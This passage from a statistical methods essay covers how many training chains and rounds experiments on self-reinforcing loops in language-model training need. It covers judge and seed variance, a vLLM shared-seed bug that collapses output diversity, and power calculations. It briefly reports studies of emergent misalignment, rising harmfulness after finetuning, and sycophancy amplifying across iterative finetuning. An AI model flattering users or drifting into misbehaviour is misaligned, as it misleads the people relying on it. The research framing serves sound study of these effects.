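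Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found a similar pattern in a safety benchmark with 141 test items and three judges, where the choice of judge contributed 43.8% of the variance and the wording of prompts less than 0.5%. In his safety and ideology tests, error bars that ignored such choices were 53% to 70% too small. Adding items makes the problem worse, because the error bars shrink while the estimate may still be off. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) also attributes 44.7% of the variance in single scores to differences between repeated calls to the same judge on the same question.

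Researchers who compare cut and intact chains can avoid much of this error by using the same judge and the same prompts for all of them. If a judge scores every chain half a point too high, the difference between groups stays the same. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) illustrates the gain from shared questions with HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. Two models that answer separate sets of that size must differ by about 11 percentage points for the difference to be significant. The threshold falls to 8 points if they answer the same problems, and to 2 to 4 points if researchers also average over many answers per problem.

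But a shared judge doesn't remove all of its bias, because judges score some models more leniently than others. In Zhu and colleagues' MT-Bench data, three different models came first depending on the judge. If cutting the loop changes a model's style as well as its flattery, a judge that favors one style will bias the comparison between groups. Changing the evaluation also doesn't affect V(rounds), which researchers can only measure by training again.

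### How far a seed can move a model

The results of finetuning depend on the random seed. *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) reported sizable differences between runs that differed only in their seed, especially on small datasets. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, found significant variation in both overall scores and individual predictions on two standard sets of language tasks.

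Pretraining, the long first stage on general text, seems steadier on average. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) assembled ten training runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Each run had a different random seed, which changed the initial weights and the composition of the training batches. Accuracy was similar across seeds except in two runs at the largest size, where the error had jumped suddenly during training. Seeds agreed much less on individual answers, with two seeds typically reaching a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5 by the end of training (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Measures of gender bias varied a lot, which van der Wal and colleagues attributed to unreliable benchmarks rather than real differences between models.

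A failure rate of two runs in ten would be a problem for a small experiment, because a group of five runs would contain at least one bad run about two thirds of the time. But ten runs are too few to estimate the rate, and no runs at the four smaller sizes went wrong in this way.

How much the seed matters also depends on what researchers measure. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes finetuning a 35-billion-parameter model under three seeds. Accuracy varied by 7.7 percentage points between seeds, more than any change of data or recipe produced. Yet the model reasoned in the intended language every time, and its reasoning stayed between 132 and 152 words long. Very few runs could therefore be enough to study the choice of language, but not to study accuracy.

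The seed can noticeably affect behaviours that matter to safety. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) compared sets of five models that differed only in their seed. Finetuning raised harmfulness in every case, but in the most extreme one the score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82, partly because the test sampled answers at random. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) found that cognitive biases varied moderately across three seeds and that averaging over the seeds gave a more stable pattern. Emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow task such as writing insecure code makes it misbehave in unrelated areas, can appear with some seeds and not others. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that it appeared consistently across seeds in only 2 of 12 open models.

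The range of 7.7 points over three runs suggests a standard deviation of about 4.5 points, and the range of 9 points over five runs suggests about 4. The second estimate is probably too high as a typical value because it comes from the most extreme case. Still, the 2 points per round in the running example don't look pessimistic.

However, none of these studies trained a chain. Each measured the spread after one course of training, which corresponds roughly to the push e(t), not sigma. If the push had a standard deviation of 4 points and nine tenths of it carried over from each round to the next, the standard deviation across chains would eventually reach 9.2 points. But the pushes might be smaller when each round moves the model only a tenth of the way towards its new data. Anyone planning a long experiment would have to run several chains to measure the actual spread.

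### Twenty rounds of one chain

Using the score from every round is a poor substitute for running more than one chain per treatment, because most of a chain's random deviation in one round carries over to the next. If a chain is 4 points above its expected level in round 10, it will probably still be about 3.6 points above it in round 11, so the second score adds little information.

To see how little, suppose that a chain has settled down and that scores k rounds apart have a correlation of rho^k. The variance of the average over T rounds is then about

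(V/T)·(1 + 2·rho + 2·rho² + 2·rho³ + …) = (V/T)·(1 + rho)/(1 − rho)

where V is the variance of a single round's score. Independent scores would give V/T, so the T rounds are worth about

T·(1 − rho)/(1 + rho)

independent observations. For 20 rounds with a correlation of 0.9, that is 20·0.1/1.9, or about one. The formula is an approximation for long runs. Adding up the 20 rounds exactly gives 1.8, which is still very little for 20 rounds of training. To get the equivalent of ten observations from a single chain, the researcher would have to run it for about 190 rounds.

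Treating the rounds as independent can produce many false positives. Suppose two groups of five chains receive the same treatment, and each chain is measured over 20 rounds. Each group has 100 scores, and a test that treats them as 100 independent observations will underestimate the standard error by a factor of 3.3. The test will then give a significant result more than half the time, instead of the correct 5%.

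The simplest remedy is to compare chains using one number from each, such as its final score or its average over the last few rounds. The chain is then the unit of replication, so researchers must run another chain to get another observation. A very long chain could show how one model's behaviour fluctuates, but it would still have only one starting model and one history. Experimenters can reduce the noise by matching each cut chain with an intact one, and each pair then counts as one observation.

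### Ten identical runs

The best-known warning about small numbers of runs comes from reinforcement learning. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), Henderson, Islam and colleagues trained a simulated running robot ten times with the same algorithm and settings, changing only the seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged the learning curves in each group. The two averages looked like results from different algorithms, and a t-test comparing the groups gave t = −9.09 and p = 0.0016.

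A valid test on identically treated runs would give a p-value that low in about one of every 625 random splits. According to the caption, the figures come from an "average 2-sample t-test across entire training distribution". This suggests the test used many points along the learning curves, and neighbouring points on a curve resemble each other, as successive rounds do.

The reported p-value of 0.0016 does look too strong. There are only 126 ways to divide ten runs into two groups of five, so a test that reshuffles the ten final scores cannot produce a p-value below 1/126, or 0.008. Getting 0.0016 requires an assumption about the distribution of the scores or data from the rest of the curve. The published t and p values also don't fit a single test, since t = −9.09 with five runs against five would normally give p ≈ 0.00002. They are probably separate averages over many points, and an average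 of p-values is not a p-value. Henderson and colleagues also don't explain how they chose the split, and anyone who tried enough splits would eventually find a striking one.

So 0.0016 should not be quoted as the chance of such a difference. The warning is still valid without it, because two groups of five identical runs had averages that were far apart. Elsewhere in the paper, Henderson and colleagues tested final scores, counting each run once. One algorithm beat another by 44% on a walking task, but the 95% confidence interval was −81% to +112%.

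### A population as one observation

Some loops run through a whole population of agents. Suppose a hundred agents learn from a shared pool of conversations and all come to use the same greeting. Counting them as a hundred observations would greatly exaggerate the evidence, because they picked up the greeting from one another.

If every pair of agents in a population has a correlation of r, then m agents count as m/(1 + (m − 1)·r) independent ones. With r = 0.5, a hundred agents and a million agents both count as about two. When the outcome belongs to the population as a whole, such as which greeting became standard, each population gives one observation, however many agents it has. Five observations therefore require five populations that exchange no data.

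### A seed that made its own loop

In *Break Step* (Liu and Han, 2026), the seed drives a collapse that experimenters could easily mistake for a property of the model.

The cause is in vLLM, a program that many researchers use to generate text with language models. To choose the next token (a word or part of a word), vLLM draws a random number from an exponential distribution with a mean of 1 for every token in the vocabulary. It divides each token's probability by that token's number and outputs the token with the largest result. Each token's chance of being chosen is therefore proportional to its probability.

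Setting one seed for a whole batch of prompts causes trouble because every request then receives the same random numbers at the same step. If a token's number at some step is x and its probability is p, it is chosen with probability exp(−x·(1 − p)/p). A token with a 5% probability and a draw of 0.05 will be chosen in 39% of the texts where it is that likely, whatever their subject. In one batch of 800 continuations from StableLM-2-1.6B, a small open model, the word "in" appeared at step 14 in 262 of them, compared with about 5 expected from its usual frequency.

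Liu and Han then put this sampler into a training loop. In each round, a model continued 4,200 short passages from Wikipedia, a filter kept 2,100 of the results, and a fresh copy of the base model trained on them. Only text passed from one round to the next. They measured diversity as the number of distinct four-word sequences in 800 texts divided by the total number of four-word sequences, and compared four ways of setting the seeds.

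| Seed rule | Same seed for the whole batch? | Same seeds every round? | StableLM-2-1.6B, start to round 3 | StableLM-3B, start to round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replayed | yes | yes | 0.98 to 0.15 | 0.98 to 0.05 |
| Fresh each round | yes | no | 0.98 to 0.95 (0.955) | 0.98 to 0.98 |
| Fixed for each request | no | yes | 1.00 to 1.00 | 1.00 to 1.00 |
| Independent | no | no | 1.00 to 1.00 | 1.00 to 1.00 |

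Diversity collapsed only when the whole batch shared a seed and that seed was reused every round. Under this condition, diversity in seven models from five families ended between 0.045 and 0.38, while with independent seeds it stayed at 0.98 or above in all seven. In the StableLM-2-1.6B chain, the meaningless phrase "Directory Wedding Simple Instructions" appeared in 2 of 800 texts at the start, then in 16, then in 577, then in all 800.

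In Liu and Han's simple model of the mechanism, training moves a token's probability some fraction of the way towards the share of texts in which it won. The token with a 5% probability and a draw of 0.05 wins 39% of the time, so if training moves its probability halfway, it rises to 22%. If the same draw returns in the next round, the token wins 84% of the time and its probability rises to 53%. After another round with that draw, it reaches 74%. With a new draw each round, a token at 5% would lose a little probability about 85% of the time and gain a larger amount the rest of the time, so on average its probability would not change.

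A fresh seed each round breaks this feedback but leaves a lot of noise, because the texts in a batch still share random draws. In Liu and Han's model, the variance of a rare token's share is about a thousand times what it would be with 2,100 independent texts, so the 2,100 texts are equivalent to about two independent ones. Liu and Han followed three such chains for eight rounds, and in two of them a single phrase eventually reached 15% and 30% of the texts, respectively.

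Most of these results rest on a single chain per setting, although a second seed gave the same contrast for three models. They are convincing because the effect is large compared with the noise that Liu and Han measured. Rerunning a chain with the same seed changed the final diversity by up to 0.017, because vLLM doesn't reproduce its calculations exactly. Running the chain on a different computer cluster changed the final diversity by up to 0.07. For StableLM-2-1.6B, changing the seed from 42 to 43 lowered the collapsed score from 0.15 to 0.07. These differences are all small compared with a fall from 0.98 to 0.15, but an experimenter looking for an effect of 0.05 would have to keep every chain on one cluster.

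Liu and Han sampled again from the collapsed StableLM-2-1.6B, using a separate seed for each request. Its diversity rose from 0.15 to 0.82, although the phrase it used most often still opened 46% of the texts. The measured collapse therefore came partly from the weights and partly from the sampler.

In other runs, different models shared a pool of text. In one population, SmolLM2-1.7B, StableLM-2-1.6B and StableLM-3B each wrote a third of the pool, and all three trained on it. With independent seeds, every model stayed at 0.999 or above. With the replayed seed, the pool as a whole fell to 0.45. The two StableLM models collapsed less than in chains of their own, ending at 0.24 and 0.14 rather than 0.16 and 0.045, while SmolLM2 hardly changed.

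Liu and Han ran a larger population of thirteen models with three seeds, which gave 39 trained models but only three independent populations. Across the thirteen models, they report a rank correlation of 0.65 (p = 0.02) between how many openings a model's first texts shared and how much diversity it kept. The test treats the thirteen models as independent, but they learned from one another's text, and those with matching vocabularies contributed the same phrases to it. The evidence for the correlation is therefore probably weaker than the p-value suggests.

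Replicates can agree for the wrong reason. If five chains all reused seed 42 in every round, they would collapse onto the same phrase and differ by a percentage point or two, which would look like an excellent replication. Giving each chain its own seed wouldn't expose the problem, because the chain with seed 43 also collapsed, though onto other phrases. Cutting the data path wouldn't expose it either. The collapse would stop, and the researchers would correctly conclude that a loop had caused it without noticing that their sampler was part of the loop. To prevent this, Liu and Han recommend computing a separate seed for each request from the chain's seed, the round and the request's number.

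This may already have affected published results. Liu and Han examined the training data that Kazdan and colleagues released from a peer-reviewed study of recursive training. The sampling script sent 64 identical empty prompts at a time under one seed, which in a test with another model produced 64 copies of each text. In one released dataset of 12,531 texts, three quarters of the rows held texts that appeared 54 to 60 times. Liu and Han did not determine how much the duplication affected the study's conclusions.

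## How many rounds and how many chains does a test need?

To test a maintenance claim, researchers compare two groups of chains, usually called arms, one with the loop cut and one with it intact. Longer runs give the behaviour more time to fade in the cut arm, which increases the difference between the arms, and more chains make a difference of a given size easier to tell from chance. Both require more training, so researchers with a fixed training budget must choose between a few long chains and many short ones.

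Since a fraction rho of the deviation survives each round once the dead time is over, the distance between the arms after T rounds is

difference(T) = gap·(1 − rho^(T−d))

The gap is the distance between the two resting levels, which is 40 − 20 = 20 points in the flattery example. With rho = 0.9 and a dead time of d = 2 rounds, the arms are 2 points apart after 3 rounds, 5.4 after 5, 11.4 after 10 and 17 after 20. Their difference reaches half the gap in round 9 and nine tenths of it in round 24.

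### From a difference to a number of chains

Whether researchers can detect a difference of 5.4 points depends on the between-run noise, sigma. Random pushes of 2 points per round gave a sigma of about 5, but the finetuning studies suggested pushes nearer 4 points. Pushes of that size would eventually produce a sigma of 9.2 points with the loop cut and 12.8 with it intact. The calculations below use a cautious planning value of 12 for both arms.

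The standard formula for comparing two averages is

chains per arm = 2·(1.96 + 0.84)²·sigma² / difference²

With n chains per arm, each arm's average has a variance of sigma²/n. The variances add, so the difference between the two averages has a variance of 2·sigma²/n, which is why the formula contains a 2. The standard error is the square root of this variance. In a two-sided test at the 5% level, an effect counts as detected when the observed difference exceeds 1.96 standard errors, because identical arms differ by that much only 5% of the time. If the true difference were exactly 1.96 standard errors, the observed difference would fall short in half of all experiments. Increasing the true difference by 0.84 standard errors raises the detection rate to 80%. The true difference therefore has to be 2.80 standard errors, or 2.80·sigma·√(2/n), and solving for n gives the formula.

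Because the difference is squared in the formula, halving it quadruples the number of chains needed. Very short runs therefore need a very large number of chains. The table uses unrounded values in place of 1.96 and 0.84, rounds up to whole chains, and gives total training in chain-rounds, where one chain-round is one round of training for one chain.

| Rounds (T) | Difference between arms | Chains per arm | Total cost in chain-rounds |
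|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.0 | 566 | 3,396 |
| 5 | 5.4 | 77 | 770 |
| 10 | 11.4 | 18 | 360 |
| 16 | 15.4 | 10 | 320 |
| 20 | 17.0 | 8 | 320 |
| 40 | 19.6 | 6 | 480 |

A three-round experiment takes more than ten times as much compute as a sixteen-round one to test the same thing. With a sigma of 5, both would need about a sixth as many chains, but the three-round experiment would still need 99 per arm.

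The formula treats sigma as known. In practice researchers estimate it from the same few chains and use a t-test, which requires a larger observed effect for significance because the estimate has error. This adds about one chain per arm, so the sixteen-round design needs 11 per arm rather than 10. The approximation is unreliable with very few chains. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, give a similar formula for showing that two methods perform alike, and advise using at least five runs per method even when the formula gives fewer.

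A version of the formula for paired runs gives half as many runs. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (Krishnamachari, 2026), a tutorial for students, gives it as n ≈ 8/(Δ/s)², where Δ is the smallest improvement worth detecting and s is the standard deviation of the differences within pairs. The 8 is (1.96 + 0.84)² rounded up, without the factor of 2. Anyone who uses the standard deviation of single chains for s will run half the chains they need.

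Researchers who expect the cut to lower the behaviour could use a one-sided test, which replaces 1.96 with 1.645 and needs about a fifth fewer chains. They would have to choose the direction before seeing any results, and they could not claim an effect if the behaviour rose.

### What five chains can detect

Many experiments start from a number of chains that the budget allows. Turning the formula round gives the *minimum detectable effect*, the smallest difference that a design detects with 80% power:

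minimum detectable effect = (1.96 + 0.84)·sigma·√(2/n)

For five chains per arm and a sigma of 12, this is 21 points, and using a t-test raises it to about 24. The loop contributes at most 20 points, so the arms can never be that far apart, however long the experiment runs. Power is about 6% after 3 rounds, barely above the 5% it would be if the loop had no effect. It rises to 26% after 10 rounds and 50% after 20, but never exceeds 64%.

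Twenty chains per arm can detect a difference of about 11 points, which the arms reach in round 10. A hundred can detect 4.8 points, which the arms reach in round 5. If sigma were 5, five chains per arm would be enough, because they could detect 10 points and the arms are that far apart by round 9. So a small number of chains is sometimes enough, and researchers can check this before training by seeing whether the minimum detectable effect is smaller than the gap they care about.

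One chain per arm is far too few at this level of noise. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026), a study of speech models, uses the rule that two single runs must differ by more than 2.77 sigma (1.96·√2) to exceed the difference that seeds alone would usually produce. In the flattery example, that is 33 points, and the researchers would need other runs to estimate sigma.

### The cheapest run length

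The cost column in the table falls and then rises again. An extra round always widens the difference, so fewer chains are enough, but every remaining chain costs more. To find where the two balance, write the total cost as 2nT and leave out everything that doesn't depend on T. What remains is

T / (1 − rho^(T−d))²

First suppose that there is no dead time. If u = T/tau is the run length measured in time constants, then rho^T = e^(−u), and the expression to minimise is u/(1 − e^(−u))². Setting its derivative to zero gives

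e^u = 1 + 2u

The solution is u ≈ 1.26. With rho = 0.9 the time constant is 9.5 rounds, so the most efficient run lasts about 12 rounds. By then the behaviour has completed 72% of its fall.

Dead time lengthens the best run by more than the number of dead rounds. With v = (T − d)/tau, the condition becomes e^v = 1 + 2v + 2d/tau. For d = 2 the solution is v ≈ 1.48, or 14 rounds after the dead time and 16 in all, which is four more than with no dead time. Every new chain has to go through the dead rounds before it yields anything, so it is more efficient to run each chain for longer. A fixed starting cost has the same effect. If preparing each chain costs as much as ten rounds of training, the cheapest run in the example takes about 21 rounds.

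Suppose a laboratory can run 320 chain-rounds in total. A test with 40 chains per arm for 4 rounds has a power of 29%. With 10 chains per arm for 16 rounds, the power is 78%, and with 4 chains per arm for 40 rounds, it is 49%.

The run length doesn't need to be exactly optimal. Before rounding to whole chains, any length from 12 to 22 rounds takes at most 6% more resources than the best one. Running too long also wastes much less than running too short. A 40-round design takes 1.5 times the resources of the best design, while a 5-round design takes 2.5 times. This matters because researchers seldom know rho well. If the true rho were 0.95 instead of 0.9 and the gap were still 20 points, ten chains per arm would have a power of only 44% after 16 rounds. When in doubt, I would plan for the larger rho.

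At the most efficient run length, the number of chains needed hardly depends on the carry-over. Without dead time, it is about twice the number that an endless run would need, for any rho. The number of chains therefore depends mainly on the ratio of sigma to the gap, while the time constant sets how long to run them.

| Carry-over (rho) | Cheapest run in rounds | Chains per arm | Total cost in chain-rounds |
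|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (restart) | 3 | 6 | 36 |
| 0.9 | 16 | 10 | 320 |
| 0.99 | 130 | 11 | 2,860 |

All three rows assume the same gap, noise and dead time. Restarting from the base model every round takes about one-ninth of the resources needed to continue from the old weights at rho = 0.9, but an experiment that restarts can't test a claim about continued training.

These results assume that the noise is the same after 3 rounds as after 40, that the cost is proportional to the number of chain-rounds, and that researchers fix the number of rounds in advance and test only the scores from the last one. Testing every round and stopping at the first significant result would give far more than 5% false positives. Averaging the scores from the last few rounds is legitimate but adds little power, because a chain's successive scores resemble one another.

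### When noise builds up

The assumption of constant noise fails when all chains start from the same model at the cut. Early rounds are then less noisy than late ones, which favours shorter runs.

In the flattery example, take pushes of 4 points per round and a measurement error of 2 points. After 5 rounds the standard deviation across chains is about 7.7 points with the loop cut and 8.4 with it intact. After 16 rounds the figures are 9.2 and 11.7. The number of chains per arm now depends on the two variances at round T:

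chains per arm = (1.96 + 0.84)²·(variance in cut arm + variance in intact arm) / difference²

The run length that needs the fewest chain-rounds falls from 16 rounds to about 12, and the number of chain-rounds falls from about 300 to about 225 before rounding. Very short runs are still impractical for almost anyone. A three-round experiment would need 179 chains per arm, down from 566.

The shift is larger if the noise never levels off. If the variance grows in proportion to the number of rounds, as it does when nothing pulls the chains back, the expression to minimise becomes the square of T/(1 − rho^(T−d)), which is smallest at about 8 rounds. Without dead time, the best choice would be a single round with as many chains as possible, because each further round would add noise faster than signal. Researchers should therefore check how quickly their chains spread before choosing a length.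 Intact chains are enough for this check, and they also provide an estimate of sigma.

### Estimating sigma from a small pilot

In *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer introduced this kind of calculation to deep reinforcement learning, after Henderson and colleagues had shown how misleading results from five runs can be. Colas and colleagues recommend running a small pilot to estimate the noise, using that estimate to choose the number of runs, and then running the full comparison.

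In a worked example, Colas and colleagues compare two ways of adding random exploration to the same algorithm, which controls a simulated running robot. In a pilot with five runs of each version, the average scores were 3,523 and 4,905, with standard deviations of 1,341 and 990. A Welch t-test, which allows the two groups to have different variances, gave p = 0.1. This could mean that there was no difference or that the pilot was too small to detect one. They calculated that a test with five runs of each version had a 51% chance of missing a true difference of that size, compared with 19% for ten runs of each. They then ran ten of each and obtained p = 0.0037.

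Their answer of 10 corresponds to a one-sided test, and the two-sided formula gives 12. They also planned for the difference they saw in the pilot, which is risky because that difference is very noisy. If a pilot exaggerates the effect, the main experiment will be too small. In a test of a maintenance claim, it is safer to plan for the smallest gap that would matter and use the pilot only to estimate sigma.

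The estimate of sigma can itself be badly off. According to Colas and colleagues, a standard deviation calculated from five runs is about 6% too low on average and can easily be 40% too low. In their example, researchers would need 17 runs per group to detect a difference of 0.9 standard deviations, but if they underestimated sigma by 40% they would choose 7. They would believe their power was 80% when it was just under 50%. In the flattery example, the same error would turn a sigma of 12 into 7.2. Researchers would then plan the sixteen-round design with 4 chains per arm, and its real power would be about a third.

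Colas and colleagues therefore advise using at least 20 runs in the pilot and more runs in the main experiment than the formula gives. This is good advice for ordinary training runs, but it is hard to follow with chains, because a pilot of 20 chains of 16 rounds takes 320 chain-rounds, as many as the whole experiment.

Knopov and Shvai tested a remedy that takes less compute, which is to calculate the number of runs needed from an upper confidence bound on the variance instead of the pilot's estimate. Using a public collection of 1,000 small image classifiers that differed only in their seed, they repeatedly simulated a pilot of five runs per method and then a fresh experiment of the calculated size. When they used the pilot's estimate, two thirds of the pilots led to experiments that were too small. The experiments were designed to succeed 80% of the time but succeeded only 66% or 60% of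 the time, depending on how strict a margin they had to meet. Using the upper bound raised these rates to 80% and 78%.

Two groups of five runs leave eight degrees of freedom, so for normally distributed data the upper 80% bound on the variance is the pilot's variance times 8/4.59, or 1.74. If a pilot in the flattery example gave a sigma of exactly 12, researchers would run 17 chains per arm instead of 10, each for 16 rounds. Including the pilot, the total would be 704 chain-rounds, more than twice the 320 they would need if they knew sigma. Knopov and Shvai found a similar increase in their simulations, where the average total at the wider margin was 50 runs, compared with 24 when the variance was known from the start. Their experiments tested whether two methods were equivalent rather than different, but underestimating the variance leaves either kind of test with too few runs.

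That total assumes that the pilot chains don't count towards the final result. Reusing them would make the number of new chains depend on data that are also in the test, so the usual false-positive rate would no longer be guaranteed.

A sigma borrowed from another experiment cannot replace a pilot. Knopov and Shvai examined 25 language models trained with the same recipe and found that the standard deviation of accuracy was 0.002 on one task and 0.061 on another. Since the number of runs depends on the square of sigma, the second task would need over 800 times as many to detect the same difference in accuracy. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* likewise reports that the required number of seeds changed by more than a factor of two when training speech increased from 460 to 960 hours. It calculates that one comparison of accents would take 94 seeds, but it bases this on the spread of only six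 runs. The paper's interpretation of that figure as "more than anyone will train" is sensible, since the usual 95% interval for a variance based on six runs would put the true requirement anywhere from about 37 to 565.

### Scores that don't follow a bell curve

The formula also assumes that the arms' averages are roughly normally distributed. With hundreds of chains, this holds for almost any distribution of single-chain results, but with only ten it depends on the shape of that distribution.

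Colas and colleagues checked this on 42 runs of one algorithm, whose scores seemed to form two clusters. They repeatedly drew two groups at random and tested for a difference. Since every run came from the same algorithm, each significant result was a false positive. With five runs per group, the Welch test had a false positive rate slightly above the expected 5%. The rate was about 10% for the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the observed scores. The bootstrap is popular because it doesn't assume a normal distribution, but five scores are too few to represent the distribution they came from. Colas and colleagues recommend the Welch test with a threshold somewhat stricter than 5%, and advise against the bootstrap with fewer than 20 runs.

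Rare, very bad runs cause a different problem, because a pilot may contain none of them. In the collection of 1,000 image classifiers, most accuracies lay close together, but the worst run was 8 percentage points below the median. A pilot of ten runs has about a 60% chance of including none of the worst 5% of runs. The researchers would then underestimate sigma and plan too small an experiment, and a bad run could easily appear in it.

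Feedback loops are particularly likely to produce clusters, because a self-reinforcing loop can amplify a trait in one chain while the trait fades in another with a different seed. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) found outcomes like this in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*. They gave open language models a trait such as sycophancy or superstitious optimism, then trained each new model on its predecessor's answers. Another model scored the traits from 1 to 100. Some chains ran for at least 20 rounds, so runs as long as those in the flattery example are feasible with small models and small datasets.

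Roe and colleagues counted a rise of 15 points or more from the fourth round onwards as amplification. They chose this threshold to stay above the run-to-run noise of their scoring method, but chains could differ by much more than that. They repeated one case in which sycophancy had grown ten times, using the same starting model with new seeds. The trait grew again in five chains and stayed level or faded in the others. A case of superstitious optimism did not recur in any of ten repeats.

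An average describes such results poorly. If half the chains climb to 80 and half sink to 20, the average of 50 describes none of them, and sigma is about 30. It may be better to count how many chains amplify. If half of the intact chains amplify and none would with the loop cut, Fisher's exact test, which compares two counts, would detect the difference with a power of 62% using ten chains per arm and 81% using twelve. Researchers would have to define amplification before looking at the scores, because a threshold chosen afterwards could create a difference between the arms. The assumed rate of one half is also uncertain, since five chains out of ten is compatible with a true rate from about 20% to 80%.

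### Loops that hold a level steady

Cutting a corrective loop, such as the one that keeps a refusal rate near 40, changes the spread across chains but not their average, so researchers have to compare the spread in the two arms.

Medical researchers have a method for this. The meta-analysis *Individual response to antidepressants for depression in adults* uses it to test whether some patients benefit from a drug more than others do. If they do, outcomes should vary more among patients who take the drug than among those who take a placebo. The two groups are compared using the logarithm of the ratio of their standard deviations. For normally distributed data, each group of n patients adds about 1/(2(n − 1)) to the variance of this logarithm, so two equal groups give it a standard error of about 1/√(n − 1).

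The rest of the calculation is the same as for averages. The true logarithm has to be 2.80 standard errors away from zero, so

chains per arm = 1 + (1.96 + 0.84)² / (ln of the ratio of standard deviations)²

If cutting the loop doubles the variance, the standard deviation rises by a factor of √2, whose natural logarithm is 0.347. The test then needs 1 + 7.85/0.347², or about 66 chains per arm. By comparison, ten chains per arm were enough to detect most of the fall in flattery.

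In the refusal example, with the same 10% correction and 2-point pushes as before, the variance takes about nine rounds to double.

| Rounds after the cut | Standard deviation, loop intact | Standard deviation, loop cut | Chains per arm | Total cost in chain-rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 379 | 3,032 |
| 9 | 4.2 | 6.0 | 66 | 1,188 |
| 25 | 4.6 | 10.0 | 14 | 700 |
| 40 | 4.6 | 12.6 | 9 | 720 |

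Here random pushes create the signal, which favours longer runs, and the most efficient runs last about 30 rounds. The figures in the last two rows are rough because the formula is a large-sample approximation. *One dataset, four meta-analyses*, a guide to such measures, recommends corrections for small samples.

More test prompts are worth using in this kind of experiment because they reduce measurement error, which adds the same amount to both variances and so pulls their ratio towards 1. If researchers estimate a refusal rate of about 40% from 400 prompts, the sampling error is 2.4 percentage points, and the nine-round design needs 100 chains per arm instead of 66. With 4,000 prompts, it needs 69.

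Unusual chains also affect a comparison of spreads much more than a comparison of averages. Excess kurtosis measures how heavy a distribution's tails are. It is 0 for a normal distribution and was 5.4 for the 1,000 image classifiers. The sampling variance of the logarithm of the estimated variance is proportional to 2 plus the excess kurtosis. If chains had tails as heavy as the classifiers did, detecting a doubled variance would take about 240 chains per arm. A test that assumed a normal distribution would also produce too many false positives, because one stray chain can double the variance of a small group.

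Finally, a change in spread is evidence of a corrective loop only if the average stays the same. *Understanding variability* describes how standard deviations often increase with the mean in biological data, and scores on a scale from 0 to 100 tend to bunch near either end. Cutting the flattery loop lowers the average from 40 to 20, which alone could narrow the spread. Dividing each group's standard deviation by its mean corrects for this when the two are proportional, but it adds the uncertainty in both groups' means, so the test needs even more chains.

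## Which experimental design gives an answer soonest?

Sixteen rounds of training can take months, so researchers may want a faster design than cutting the loop and waiting. They can disturb the behaviour once, compare two copies of the same model, test each link of the loop separately, or watch for an early sign of the later outcome. Testing one link takes a single round, but it cannot show that the loop maintains the behaviour.

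### One knock or a lasting cut

Ecologists run *pulse* experiments, in which they disturb a system once and watch it recover, and *press* experiments, in which they keep the disturbance going. Bender, Case and Gilpin introduced the terms in 1984. A fire is an example of a pulse. Examples of a press include a lasting change in land use and permanently cutting a feedback loop.

To apply a pulse in the flattery example, researchers could train a model on extra flattering answers for one round, raising its score by 20 points, and then return to the usual recipe. If we ignore dead time, the extra flattery shrinks each round to 95% of its previous size if the loop is intact and to 90% if it is cut.

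| Rounds | Knock remaining, loop intact | Knock remaining, loop cut | Difference | Difference from a lasting cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.0 | 18.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 15.5 | 11.8 | 3.7 | 8.2 |
| 13 | 10.3 | 5.1 | 5.2 | 14.9 |
| 20 | 7.2 | 2.4 | 4.7 | 17.6 |
| 40 | 2.6 | 0.3 | 2.3 | 19.7 |

The two recovery curves are never more than about 5 points apart. They are furthest apart at round 13, by which time a lasting cut gives a difference nearly three times as large. The number of chains needed is inversely proportional to the square of the difference, so the knock takes about eight times as many, or 85 per arm instead of 11 with a sigma of 12. The figure of 85 assumes that researchers already know the levels to which the chains return. If they don't, they also need undisturbed chains in both arms for comparison, which quadruples the total number of chains.

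A larger knock would help, because the difference grows in proportion to it. But matching the lasting cut would take a knock of about 58 points, which would raise a score of 40 almost to the top of the scale, where the linear equation probably doesn't hold.

Jaggi, Tuljapurkar and colleagues (2026), in *Transient dynamics and nonlinear fitness*, show why a press does better. They treat it as a series of pulses, one in every time step, whose fading effects add up. In the same way, the 2 points that the cut removes from the flattery score each round add up to 20. The pattern also appeared in a four-year field experiment reported in *Nutrient Presses and Pulses Differentially Impact Plants, Herbivores, Detritivores* (the nutrient experiment), which tracked 19 measures of plants and arthropods. With some exceptions, one year of fertiliser raised these measures at first, but by the fourth year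 they were back at the level of untreated plots. In plots fertilised every year, the measures stayed higher throughout.

A long press gives other parts of the system time to react. In a simulation in *Cryptic Population Dynamics*, a small lasting change in the number of predators allows one type of prey to drive out another. The prey population then changes so much that an observer would greatly overestimate the effect of predation itself. Similarly, if the archived ratings happened to favour short answers, the model's answers would get shorter over twenty rounds of training. The flattery score would then fall partly because shorter answers leave less room for praise.

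Recovery from a knock doesn't by itself prove that a loop exists, since a behaviour with only an outside cause also returns to its resting level. The speed of the return doesn't prove it either. A behaviour with c = 2, rho = 0.95 and no loop rests at 40 and loses 5% of any deviation each round, just as the flattery does. Without dead time, the two respond identically to every knock, and only cutting the loop can distinguish them.

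Knocks are much more useful for studying a corrective loop when combined with a cut. Suppose researchers push the refusal rate from its target of 40 up to 60, then switch off the correction in half of the chains. In those chains the rate stays near 60, because nothing else in this example pulls it back. In the others, a 10% correction brings it down to 51.8 after five rounds. With random pushes of 2 points per round and no measurement error, the formula gives four chains per arm, and a t-test would need five or six. The experiment therefore takes at most 60 chain-rounds, compared with about 700 to detect the same loop from the spread of undisturbed chains.

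### Two copies of one model

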